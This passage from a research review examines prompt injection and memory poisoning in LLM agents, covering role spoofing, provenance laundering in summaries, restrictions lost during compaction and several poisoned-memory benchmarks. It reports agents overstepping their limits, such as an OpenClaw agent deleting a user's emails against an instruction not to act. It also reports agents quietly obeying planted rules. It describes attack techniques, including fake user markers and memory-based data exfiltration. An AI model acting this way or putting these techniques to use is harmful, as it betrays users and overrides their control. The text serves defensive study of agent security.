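Even with shared embeddings, a model could track who said what. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, note that even a small model could do it by looking back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role next to it. But training doesn't reliably teach models this rule. In ordinary conversations, user messages also sound like user messages and have the usual formatting around them, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of these cues.

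Edelman and colleagues put requests into tool results and made them look and sound like user messages. The software encoded the fake markers as ordinary text, as it should. Because models refuse some requests from anyone, the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the same requests for the real user. These are some of the results from AgentDojo's office tasks:

| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out from a tool result |
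|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 obeyed the fake user about as often as the real one. The test allowed any characters in a tool result, so an application that escapes markers might be less vulnerable. But Ye and colleagues found, using relabelled user messages, that models can also judge who wrote a text by its style alone. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, they found that the success rate rose from 2 percent to 70 percent as the model's internal activity more strongly marked the command as user text. Stating that the text came from the user could increase this effect.

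Training a model to ignore one misleading cue may not protect it against others. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style and another to ignore fake markers. Each learned to resist new attacks of the kind it had trained on. But the copy trained on fake markers became no better at resisting misleading style, and the copy trained on misleading style improved only slightly against fake markers.

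A program can check for this confusion from outside the model, because it knows the true role of every message. Edelman and colleagues adapted Ye and colleagues' classifiers to raise an alarm if part of a tool result registers as something other than a tool result. The adapted classifiers worked better than classifiers trained on real attacks. Asking the model who had written a passage was less reliable, because an attacker could tell the model what to answer.

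These classifiers can't detect when a model correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a tool and still follows it. This can be appropriate, for example when the user asks the model to follow the assembly instructions for a bookcase. SecPO's definition of prompt injection excludes such cases, but agents encounter them often, and a model that ignored every instruction in a document would be less useful.

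Separate channels also depend on software assigning each piece of text the right role. Bedrock put its saved summary among the system instructions, so even a model that tracked roles perfectly might still have followed the planted memory.

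## Summaries that lose the source of a claim

Fake tags caused Bedrock's summarizer to copy a web page's commands into memory. Even without tampering, a summary can raise the authority of outside text by leaving out where the text came from.

### When agents summarize

Some agents, like the Bedrock assistant, summarize a session when it ends. Others write long-term notes as they work. Agents also compact their context during long tasks. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request compaction or set a token count that triggers it, and they can keep the latest turns word for word. A rule the user stated at the start is therefore among the first things condensed.

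Most coding agents compact when the context is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. A long task can involve many compactions. At the lowest threshold they tested, OpenAI's models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. Each later summary builds on an earlier one, so a detail the first summary omits usually stays lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

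Compaction can also prompt an agent to write long-term notes. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its testing framework Inspect, describes a warning that tells the model to save content to memory before compaction. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, can also save notes to disk before compaction. This protects useful details, but the agent chooses what to remember while its context is full of outside text.

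### What an accurate summary can leave out

Suppose a choir's secretary uses an agent to plan a concert. The agent reads a forum about the concert hall, where a stranger has written, "I think the piano's gone flat. Someone should get it tuned before the next concert." The agent writes in its notes, "Piano flat. Tune before concert."

The note is a fair summary of the post, but it leaves out who made the remark and that they were unsure, and it makes a suggestion to nobody in particular look like a task. An agent that can book services might now hire a piano tuner, although the secretary has never mentioned the piano.

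*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often ordinary summarization, with no attacker involved, loses a claim's uncertainty. The original notes stated that someone had called an action authorized and that nobody had verified this. Of 60 summaries, 10 to 13 percent presented the authorization as a fact. The rate was much higher when models compressed the notes for long-term memory. Across 250 outputs from five models with at most 14 billion parameters, it ranged from 36 percent for Mistral-7B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Some outputs kept the warning but separated it from the claim. One described an action as authorized and within policy, then added that verification was not available, without specifying what was unverified.

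*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives an example from mem0, a product that extracts facts from conversations. Mem0 turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the statement that Alice had administrator clearance, and an agent that controlled access acted on it. The agent acted on the stored claim 81 percent of the time, with or without the words "a user states", but never did so when "a user thinks" was added. A memory that records the source of a claim can therefore still mislead an agent if it omits the source's uncertainty.

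People can also remember a claim while misremembering who made it, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Software, however, can record the source when the text arrives, before a model rewrites anything.

### Defining provenance laundering

A summary launders provenance if it keeps a claim but loses the untrusted source that should limit the claim's authority. The rule against this from Xu and colleagues can be written as

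$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here $q$ is a claim in the memory $m$, $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources that support it, $\text{auth}$ is the authority of a claim or source, and $\preceq$ means "no higher than". A claim should have no more authority than its least authoritative source, unless the platform has recorded that the user confirmed that specific claim for that purpose.

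The forum post could lead to several kinds of memory, and only the last in this table is laundering:

| What happened | Stored note | Why it is or isn't laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim storage | The whole post, marked as a forum post | The source is intact |
| Model error | "The choir has already paid a tuner" | No source contained this |
| Legitimate learning | "A forum user suspects the piano is flat" | The claim has no more authority than before |
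| Laundering | "The secretary wants the piano tuned" | A stranger's suggestion now looks like the user's wish |

An agent can still obey a planted instruction when its memory stores text verbatim. Xu and colleagues stored the original text of 30 attacks without summarizing it, using the same cases as in their tests of Mistral-7B. All 30 attacks succeeded, even though the source of each memory was not disguised.

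Model errors need a different remedy, because recording sources doesn't correct an invented fact. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) separates errors into omission, corruption and hallucination, and trains models to avoid them by checking each change to the memory. One faulty entry in its examples describes a genus of cactus and then breaks off into "John W." Errors and laundering can occur together, as in the mem0 example, where the summary lost the speaker's doubt and changed a promotion into a security clearance.

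Legitimate learning is worth protecting. The agent should remember the hall's opening hours from its website, even though the website can't authorize any spending.

When a summary loses the source of a claim, the consequences depend on how the memory is used. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) compares a user saying they live in Seattle with a third party saying it about them. Both statements can produce the memory "The user lives in Seattle", but only the user's own statement should be enough to change the address in their profile. The paper calls this loss of distinction "authority collapse".

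### Three difficult cases

**A user repeats a claim from the web.** Suppose the secretary reads the forum and tells the agent that the piano is flat. The note "The secretary says the piano is flat" correctly records who told the agent. But the secretary may know no more than the stranger on the forum did, so the note is still weak evidence about the piano. If the secretary instead says "Get it tuned", that is a valid instruction even if the piano isn't flat.

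If the agent has also read the forum, applying the formula literally would give the secretary's instruction only the forum's authority, because the forum also supports the claim that the piano needs tuning. The exception for recorded confirmations avoids this, but it should depend on a record of the secretary's own words, since a summary can misreport those too.

**A summary can mix two sources.** Suppose the secretary asks the agent to pay the hall's £200 deposit, and an email from an unknown address gives the account number. The agent then writes the note "Pay the £200 deposit to account 4471." If the program records the secretary as the source of the whole note, the account number will seem to be the secretary's too, but if it records the email as the source, a genuine instruction will seem untrusted. The program should keep a source for each claim, or even for each detail. The payment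 depends on the emailed account number, so the agent should confirm that number before it pays.

**A user approves part of a suggestion.** The agent proposes moving the rehearsal to Tuesday, hiring a tuner and ordering programmes from a printer that the hall's website recommends. The secretary replies, "Tuesday's fine." If the summary reads, "The secretary approved the plan", it wrongly presents the other two suggestions as the secretary's decisions. Similarly, approving one tuning for £90 doesn't mean approving a tuning before every concert. Xu and colleagues' rule allows for limits on the amount and time an approval covers, but their experiments used a simple yes or no, so they don't show how well software can track partial consent.

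### How often summaries laundered claims

Xu and colleagues' tests had two stages. In the first, a model read outside content and wrote a memory, with instructions to write helpful memories but none to track sources. In the second, an agent received the memory during a later task and could take a sensitive action that the user hadn't authorized.

The attack success rate was the share of malicious cases in which the agent took that action. The laundering rate was the share in which the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. For each model, there were 30 synthetic attacks and 96 based on AgentDojo:

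| Model that wrote the memories | Synthetic: attack succeeded | Synthetic: memory laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: memory laundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.7% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
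| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 90.0% | 5.2% | 96.9% |

The share of attacks that succeed can be very different from the share of memories that lose their source. With Qwen2.5-3B's memories, 8 of the 96 AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 95 of the 96 memories had lost their source. At least 87 of those 95 did no harm in the test's one later task, but they would still be in storage for the next task.

If a memory had an 8.3 percent chance of causing harm in each of ten later tasks, and the tasks were independent, the chance of harm at least once would be

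$$1 - (1 - 0.083)^{10} \approx 0.58$$

Real tasks aren't independent in this way. Some memories may never come up again, while others may affect every similar request, so a low success rate in one task doesn't show that the memory is clean.

The rate may also be low because the agent rarely completed any action. With Qwen2.5-14B's memories and no defence, it completed only 1 of 24 legitimate AgentDojo actions that the user had confirmed, so it is a poor test of whether an agent would follow an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo success also depended heavily on which model wrote the memories. It rose from 5.2 percent with the smallest Qwen model to 49 percent with the largest, while laundering was nearly universal throughout.

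These figures suggest that laundering can be common, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is in real products. The samples are small, and the 28 successes out of 30 with Qwen2.5-14B are compatible with a true rate from about 78 to 99 percent. The prompt didn't ask for sources, and most of the models were small and are now old. Xu and colleagues also tested memories from Llama 3.3 70B in a separate set of 1,046 cases. All the attacks in that set succeeded, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem by itself.

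### Filters that read the summary

Xu and colleagues also tried several filters on the finished memories. The prompt filter checked for well-known injection phrases. The content filter checked more broadly for risky content, such as web addresses and words about payments, passwords or deletion. The target filter blocked memories that named something to act on, and the confirmation filter blocked risky text unless it included a phrase saying the user had confirmed it.

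They used the 30 synthetic attacks and 30 adaptive ones, which used techniques such as indirect references and splitting the request between passages. Each set also had 12 legitimate cases. With memories from Qwen2.5-14B, the results were as follows:

| Filter | Synthetic: attacks that succeeded | Synthetic: legitimate cases blocked | Adaptive: attacks that succeeded | Adaptive: legitimate cases blocked |
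|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Prompt filter | 93.3% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Target filter | 73.3% | 50% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Confirmation filter | 40.0% | 100% | 3.3% | 0% |

The prompt filter made no difference, because the summaries no longer contained the phrases it screened for. The content filter stopped most of the synthetic attacks but blocked half of the legitimate cases, which also mention payments and deletions. It stopped none of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

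The confirmation filter appears to do very well on the adaptive cases, but it let through 26.7 percent of attacks on adaptive memories from Mistral-7B. It also blocked every legitimate synthetic case and relies on a phrase that an attacker could include. A developer who tested only one set of cases could easily have chosen the wrong filter.

These filters searched for particular words and patterns, so a filter that uses a capable model would probably do better. But no filter can recover information that is missing from its input. Let $H_1$ be a conversation in which the user says they live in Seattle, and $H_2$ one in which only a third party says so. If the consolidation process $C$ turns both into the same memory, then for any filter $F$ that reads only the memory,

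$$F(C(H_1)) = F(C(H_2))$$

If two memories have the same text but different sources, a filter that uses only the text has to accept both or block both. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as a separate record of the source.

### Does paraphrasing clean untrusted text?

Paraphrasing what an agent reads helps against attacks that depend on exact wording. A model that restates a page in plain language will usually drop fake tags and invisible characters. Paraphrasing should also disrupt attacks whose wording someone has optimized for a particular model, since small changes can spoil them.

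An attack that depends on the meaning of a request can survive summarization. "Send the receipts to this address" is still a request after a model rewords it as "Receipts go to this address", and the new version looks more like settled practice. Paraphrasing can also remove the odd phrasing that would have alerted a filter and give the request the same style as the agent's other notes. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who wrote a text largely by its style, so the matching style may make the request more convincing.

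Repeated summarization doesn't seem to remove planted claims. *Compaction Laundering* put planted claims through five rounds of summarization in 54 separate runs. Every claim that was present after the first round was still present after the fifth, even though the wording changed each time. The first summary is therefore the best place to stop a planted claim.

Summaries can preserve the source of a claim if the summarizer receives it in a reliable form. The same paper tested the summarization code and prompts of nine coding agents. Five flattened the conversation into plain text first, and their summaries recorded a planted approval as the user's own in 87 to 100 percent of runs. The other four kept each message's role in a separate field and never made this error in 15 runs each. Their summaries often included the planted text but attributed it to a document the agent had read.

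Paraphrasing can remove suspicious wording, so it makes sense to scan the original text first and keep a separate record of its source alongside the paraphrase. Paraphrasing is then a useful extra step, but a clean-looking paraphrase is no reason to trust the content more.

### When compaction drops a restriction

Summaries can also omit instructions that a user actually gave. If the secretary tells the agent not to pay anyone without asking, and the summary keeps the list of payments but drops that condition, the agent may pay without asking.

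Something like this may have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue described asking OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the condition "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

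The accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

The cause is also less certain than it first appeared. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue mentioned removing instructions to "be proactive" beforehand, but possibly missing some. Yue hadn't worked that part out yet. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because those messages arrived after the deletions had begun. Yue's explanation is plausible, but the posts don't include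 the summary, which could have confirmed it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act yet. After compaction, the agent received a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterward.

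The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the restriction was missing. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

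*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. Across seven models, agents never broke a rule while they could see it in full, but broke it in 30 percent of cases after compaction. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary lacked it and never when the rule was restored. Context length doesn't explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in a long, uncompacted context.

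Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organization, such as a $100 spending limit. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety rules such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models learn many general safety rules in training, but a particular choir's spending limit is available to them only if it is in the context. Chen used very short summaries, so these figures are closer to a stress test than to normal use. Shortening the summaries from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7 to 28 percent.

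Estimates of how many restrictions survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17 percent of the restrictions they inserted, on average. Many of their long conversations were made by joining unrelated ones, so a single restriction was easy to overlook. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81 percent of 269 user requirements. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary use, but the losses were uneven:

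| Type of requirement | Lost in the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules against cheating on a programming benchmark. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summarization prompt explicitly called for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. Newer models may do better. The agents' scores often didn't reveal the loss, because the benchmark mainly measured whether the program worked.

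Asking for a better summary therefore only partly fixes the problem. It is more reliable to keep restrictions out of the summary and add them back word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to find restrictions in the conversation, and it preserved more than 90 percent of them. For serious actions such as deleting emails, it would be safer still if software outside the model blocked the delete tool until the user approved.

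A program that collects restrictions should take them only from the user's own messages. If it also collected them from web pages and emails, it could save a stranger's instruction word for word and repeat it after every compaction as though the user had given it.

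## How often planted memories change later behaviour

Xu and colleagues' tests showed that a memory may lose its source yet do no harm in a later task. To measure how often planted memories change what an agent does, researchers have to trace them from the attacker's text to an action in a later session.

### Four stages

Xie and colleagues divide such an attack into injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. Suppose a dog owner asks an agent to compare kennels, and one kennel has hidden a message to AI agents on its website:

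1. Injection: the agent reads the hidden message along with the prices.
2. Persistence: the agent saves a note that this kennel is the owner's usual choice.
3. Incorporation: a month later, the owner asks for a booking, and the program loads the note into the context.
4. Activation: the agent books that kennel without comparing it with others.

The attack fails if any stage fails. The agent may not save the note, may never look it up, or may load it and still book the cheapest kennel because the owner asked for that.

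Stored cross-site scripting has the same delay, because the attacker's script stays on the website until another visitor's browser runs it. The attacker doesn't have to be online at the time or know who the visitors will be, just as the kennel's owner doesn't have to know when the dog owner will next go on holiday.

The comparison with a browser is less exact at the last stage. A browser follows fixed rules, so a script that works once will usually work for every visitor with the same browser, whereas a model may follow a planted note on one occasion and ignore it on another. Researchers therefore have to measure how often each stage succeeds.

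### Results from XSPI-Bench

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench, a benchmark of 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The agent works in an isolated environment modelled on OpenClaw, with a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. In the first session, it receives the attacker's request and may save something. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation and start a new session with an ordinary request from the victim, so the attack can reach the second session only through stored state. They ran every case three times and tested five models.

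On average, the agents wrote the planted content to storage in 77.4 percent of attempts. They later loaded 86.3 percent of what they had written and acted on 64.6 percent of what they had loaded. The attack worked from start to finish in 41.9 percent of attempts.

Let $N$ be the number of attempts, $N_W$ the number written, $N_I$ the number written and later loaded, and $N_A$ the number that also changed the agent's behaviour. For a single set of attempts, the stages multiply exactly because the numbers in the middle cancel:

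$$\frac{N_W}{N} \times \frac{N_I}{N_W} \times \frac{N_A}{N_I} = \frac{N_A}{N}$$

But multiplying the three published averages gives $0.774 \times 0.863 \times 0.646 \approx 0.432$, slightly more than 41.9 percent. The gap arises because the models that wrote the most were often not the ones that acted the most. Two models in the shopping cases make this easier to see:

| Model | Written | Loaded, if written | Acted on, if loaded | All stages |
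|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of the two | 66.7% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 31.5% |

Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives about 39 percent, but the true average is 31.5 percent. The product is too high because neither model both writes fairly often and acts fairly often.

The table also shows that a total can mislead a developer, because two models with similar totals can need different fixes. GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the planted content but always acted on it once it was loaded, while Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly everything and then mostly ignored it.

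Across the benchmark, when agents didn't write the planted content to memory, 71.3 percent of the time it was because they explicitly refused. When they wrote the content but didn't load it later, the usual reason (79.4 percent) was that they never searched their memory. Content in files that the program adds to every session was always loaded, while agents loaded only about half of the content they had to search for. An attacker would therefore do best to get a line into a file such as Claude Code's index of notes, which the program loads every time.

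Xie and colleagues tried four open-source detectors of harmful or injected text, and all of them missed most attacks. The best caught 14.8 percent in the first session and 36.2 percent when the stored content reappeared. One caught none in the first session.

The 41.9 percent figure comes from attempts that all began with the attacker's request reaching the agent. Nobody knows how often that happens outside a laboratory, so the figure isn't the chance that an ordinary user's agent will be misled by a planted memory.

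### False facts work better than false preferences

Xie and colleagues also sorted the attacks by goal. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded in 73.6 percent of attempts, attacks on the agent's actions in 35.5 percent, and attacks on its preferences in 6.8 percent.

Their explanation is that a false fact only has to be believed, while a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent is already using. If the dog owner asks for the cheapest kennel, a note recommending an expensive one conflicts with the request. The agent may have no reason to check a note that the cheapest kennel has closed, because that note is consistent with the request.

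The low rate for preferences is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can often get the same result by planting a false fact. Instead of planting a preference for the expensive kennel, its owner could plant the claim that the others have closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also far above the average in the finance cases, where it followed planted preferences in 41.2 percent of attempts, though its results varied a lot between runs.

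### When the agent finishes the job normally

A planted memory is harder to notice if the agent follows it while also doing what the user asked. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. In one example, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and the researchers remove the note. In a new session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent writes a complete one with the wrong recipient.

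The benchmark has 288 cases, of which 192 are indirect, meaning that the planted rule arrives in outside content. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models, and ran every case three times. That gave 576 indirect attempts per setup. The first two columns of figures come from their results, and the last one combines them:

| Agent and model | Kept the rule | Followed it, if kept | Kept and followed it, out of all attempts |
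|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The headline result, in the middle column, ranges from 59.38 to 76.39 percent and covers only the attempts in which the agent had kept the planted rule. By that measure, OpenClaw with Gemini looks clearly worse than Claude Code with GPT-5. Across all attempts, however, the two are level at 330 successful attacks each, because Claude Code with GPT-5 kept more of the planted rules.

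Averaged over the four setups, the agent followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no anomaly, such as looping or contradicting itself, in 55.71 percent of the attempts where the rule was retained. A user who checked only whether the summary was complete would have missed the problem. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, was the judge, and it didn't count obeying the planted rule by itself as an anomaly.

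The retention rates need more caution because the user's task in the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention from the imported material. If the agent didn't save the rule, the researchers allowed one follow-up in the same session. The agents' keeping most of the rules is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of what an agent would keep if someone had only asked it to summarize a page.

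Asking an agent to follow a file's conventions is weak evidence that the user wants to pay a different company. One could argue that the agent was right to save the rule because the user had told it to adopt those conventions, but this treats approval of one thing as approval of everything else.

The same researchers ran smaller experiments in which the agent saw the planted content once, with no follow-up. In each, it kept the rule in at most 60 percent of cases, although those cases also differed in other ways. One experiment put four unrelated work sessions between the planting and the test. Claude Code then followed the rule in 30 percent of all cases with GPT-5, down from 35 percent, and in 20 percent with Gemini, down from 25 percent, so a few days of ordinary work wouldn't reliably remove the rule.

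In another experiment, a picture on a web page contained the planted rule. The agent later ranked the attacker's product first in 40 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent after a clean picture. The comparison is needed because an agent sometimes makes the attacker's preferred choice even without a planted rule, and those cases would otherwise be counted as successful attacks.

### What the attacker has to be able to do

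Early research on poisoned memory gave the attacker more access than most people on the web have. *AgentPoison* (2024) tested an attack on three agents. The attacker puts records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and the records take effect when a later request contains a particular trigger. This is a fair model of someone who has broken into the store, but most strangers can't write to it.

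*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. The attacker sends a series of requests that get the agent to save faulty reasoning, such as reasoning that confuses one patient with another. When a second user asks about the first patient, the agent finds the saved example and copies its mistake. On agents that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attacker got the records into memory in 98.2 percent of cases and produced the intended faulty reasoning in 76.8 percent.

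MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many agent frameworks pool their records to give the agent more examples to learn from. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, call it unrealistic because users typically have separate memories. The assumption can hold for some products and not others. A hospital might well give its staff one shared assistant, but there is no good reason for a personal assistant to mix its users' memories. The 76.8 percent figure is therefore evidence of a risk to agents with shared memory, but little evidence of one to personal assistants.

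In the attack Zou and colleagues tested, the attacker can only change content on a web page, such as a product listing. An agent visits the page during one task, and its record of that task later serves as an example for a different task on another website. The tests used imitations of real kinds of websites. The attack succeeded in up to 32.5 percent of cases with GPT-5-mini, 23.4 percent with GPT-5.2 and 19.5 percent with GPT-OSS-120B.

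Limiting the agent to the website it needs wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent read the planted text while it was allowed on the first site and acted on it while it was allowed on the second. The attack also succeeded up to eight times as often when the researchers made the websites drop clicks or garble text. A stuck agent seems more likely to try whatever it finds in its memory, and real websites malfunction often enough for this to matter.

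The experiment covers only part of the four stages. The agent didn't have to decide what to save, because its memory was the complete, unedited record of the earlier task, and that record went straight into the new conversation. Zou and colleagues leave open whether a summary would have removed the planted text or made it more convincing. Summaries often make untrusted claims look reliable, so it would be unwise to assume that a summary would have removed the text.

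In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested both whether assistants store planted memories and whether they later act on them. They used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user. Assistants saved these in up to 99.8 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95 percent with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model.

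### The same attack on five memory systems

These studies differ in their models, tasks and memory systems all at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, kept the tasks fixed and changed the memory system. Each run was a series of between 3 and 35 tasks of one kind, such as banking. A planted instruction appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. These are the results with GPT-5.6-Luna:

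| Memory system | Planted text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps the full text of a session, but a search returns short facts extracted from that text. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the planted instruction was stored word for word, but the facts returned by the search didn't include it.

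The attack affected more runs on Graphiti, but about twice the share of tasks on Letta, because it kept recurring in the Letta runs where it worked. Which system is safer therefore depends on the harm being considered. The number of affected runs is more relevant when a single failure is serious, such as a bank transfer to a thief, while the share of affected tasks may matter more for slightly biased advice.

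The results also depend on how much the attacker refines the planted text. Yang and colleagues had a second model rewrite the text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. This raised the share of affected tasks for every system, and for Letta it rose from 15.3 to 46.3 percent. Letta stored the text no more often than before, but the agent was much more likely to act on it after retrieving it.

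Planted text can have less effect when an agent's memory already holds many ordinary conversations. In longer runs that mixed different kinds of tasks, the attack affected about 15 percent of later tasks with Letta, but none when the researchers first filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations. With more stored text to choose from, Letta retrieved the planted text in 7.9 percent of later tasks, down from 55.7 percent. Memora was less well protected. The attack affected only 5.3 percent of its later tasks, but still affected 45.2 percent of its runs at least once. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to long-term users, though not equally for every product.

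Planted memories also multiplied. When an agent acts on one, its record of that session can become another memory with the same instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so a user who deletes the original entry may leave copies behind.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

It's tempting to put these results in order, with 99.8 percent at the top and 6.8 percent at the bottom. The order would mean very little, because even the phrase "attack success rate" has a different meaning in each of these benchmarks:

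- Xie and colleagues count later sessions in which the attack reached its goal, out of all attempts.
- Wang and colleagues count the same kind of outcome, but only out of attempts in which the agent had kept the rule.
- *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts cases in which the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the agent's memory. Changed behaviour in a later session has a separate measure.
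- Yang and colleagues count attacks that succeed at once, in the session where the agent first reads the planted text. They exclude that session from their measures of later behaviour.

An agent that saved every planted instruction and never obeyed one would score close to 100 percent on the third definition and zero on the first. Other labels also have more than one definition. For example, two of these benchmarks report a rate called RSR, but *MemoryDojo* defines it as the share of later tasks in which the planted text was retrieved, while in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* it reflects what the agent then did.

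Using the same denominator wouldn't make the results comparable, because the cases differ too. In XSPI-Bench, planted preferences succeeded in 6.8 percent of attempts. In MemHarmBench, agents that had kept a rule about which option to rank first followed it 53 percent of the time. Counting only agents that kept the rule explains only a little of this gap, since every MemHarmBench setup kept it in at least three quarters of the ranking cases. A more likely reason is that the user in MemHarmBench had asked the agent to adopt the rule, while the agent in XSPI-Bench had to weigh the preference against its existing criteria.

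Comparisons within one study are safer. Readers can reasonably conclude from XSPI-Bench that its false facts worked better than its false preferences, and from MemoryDojo that the choice of memory system matters. To make results comparable between studies, researchers would have to publish the counts for all four stages, the number of attempts they started with, and how often the agent made the attacker's choice without a planted memory.

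### False memories in ChatGPT

All these rates come from test environments, but researchers have also planted memories in products that people use. In 2024, soon after OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to plant memories through a shared document, an uploaded image and a web page. He describes the tests in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red. ChatGPT saved each item on a list in the document as a separate memory and used these memories in a new conversation. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from the web page, and Rehberger's later attempts with the page worked only some of the time.

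OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then combined the false memories with a known way of leaking data. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a website plants an instruction that ChatGPT loads into every later conversation. The instruction makes the Mac app request an invisible image from the attacker's server, and the image's address contains what the user has typed. The leak continues even if the user closes the website and starts a new conversation.

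OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app blocked the route by which data left, but a website or document could still plant memories. Blocking that route was a sensible priority because it stops the theft no matter how the instruction got in, but it doesn't stop a false memory from corrupting the answers the user reads. Rehberger's objection to OpenAI's decision therefore seems right, since a stranger who can edit an assistant's memories about its user has crossed a security boundary even if no data leaks.

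### Companies that ask to be remembered

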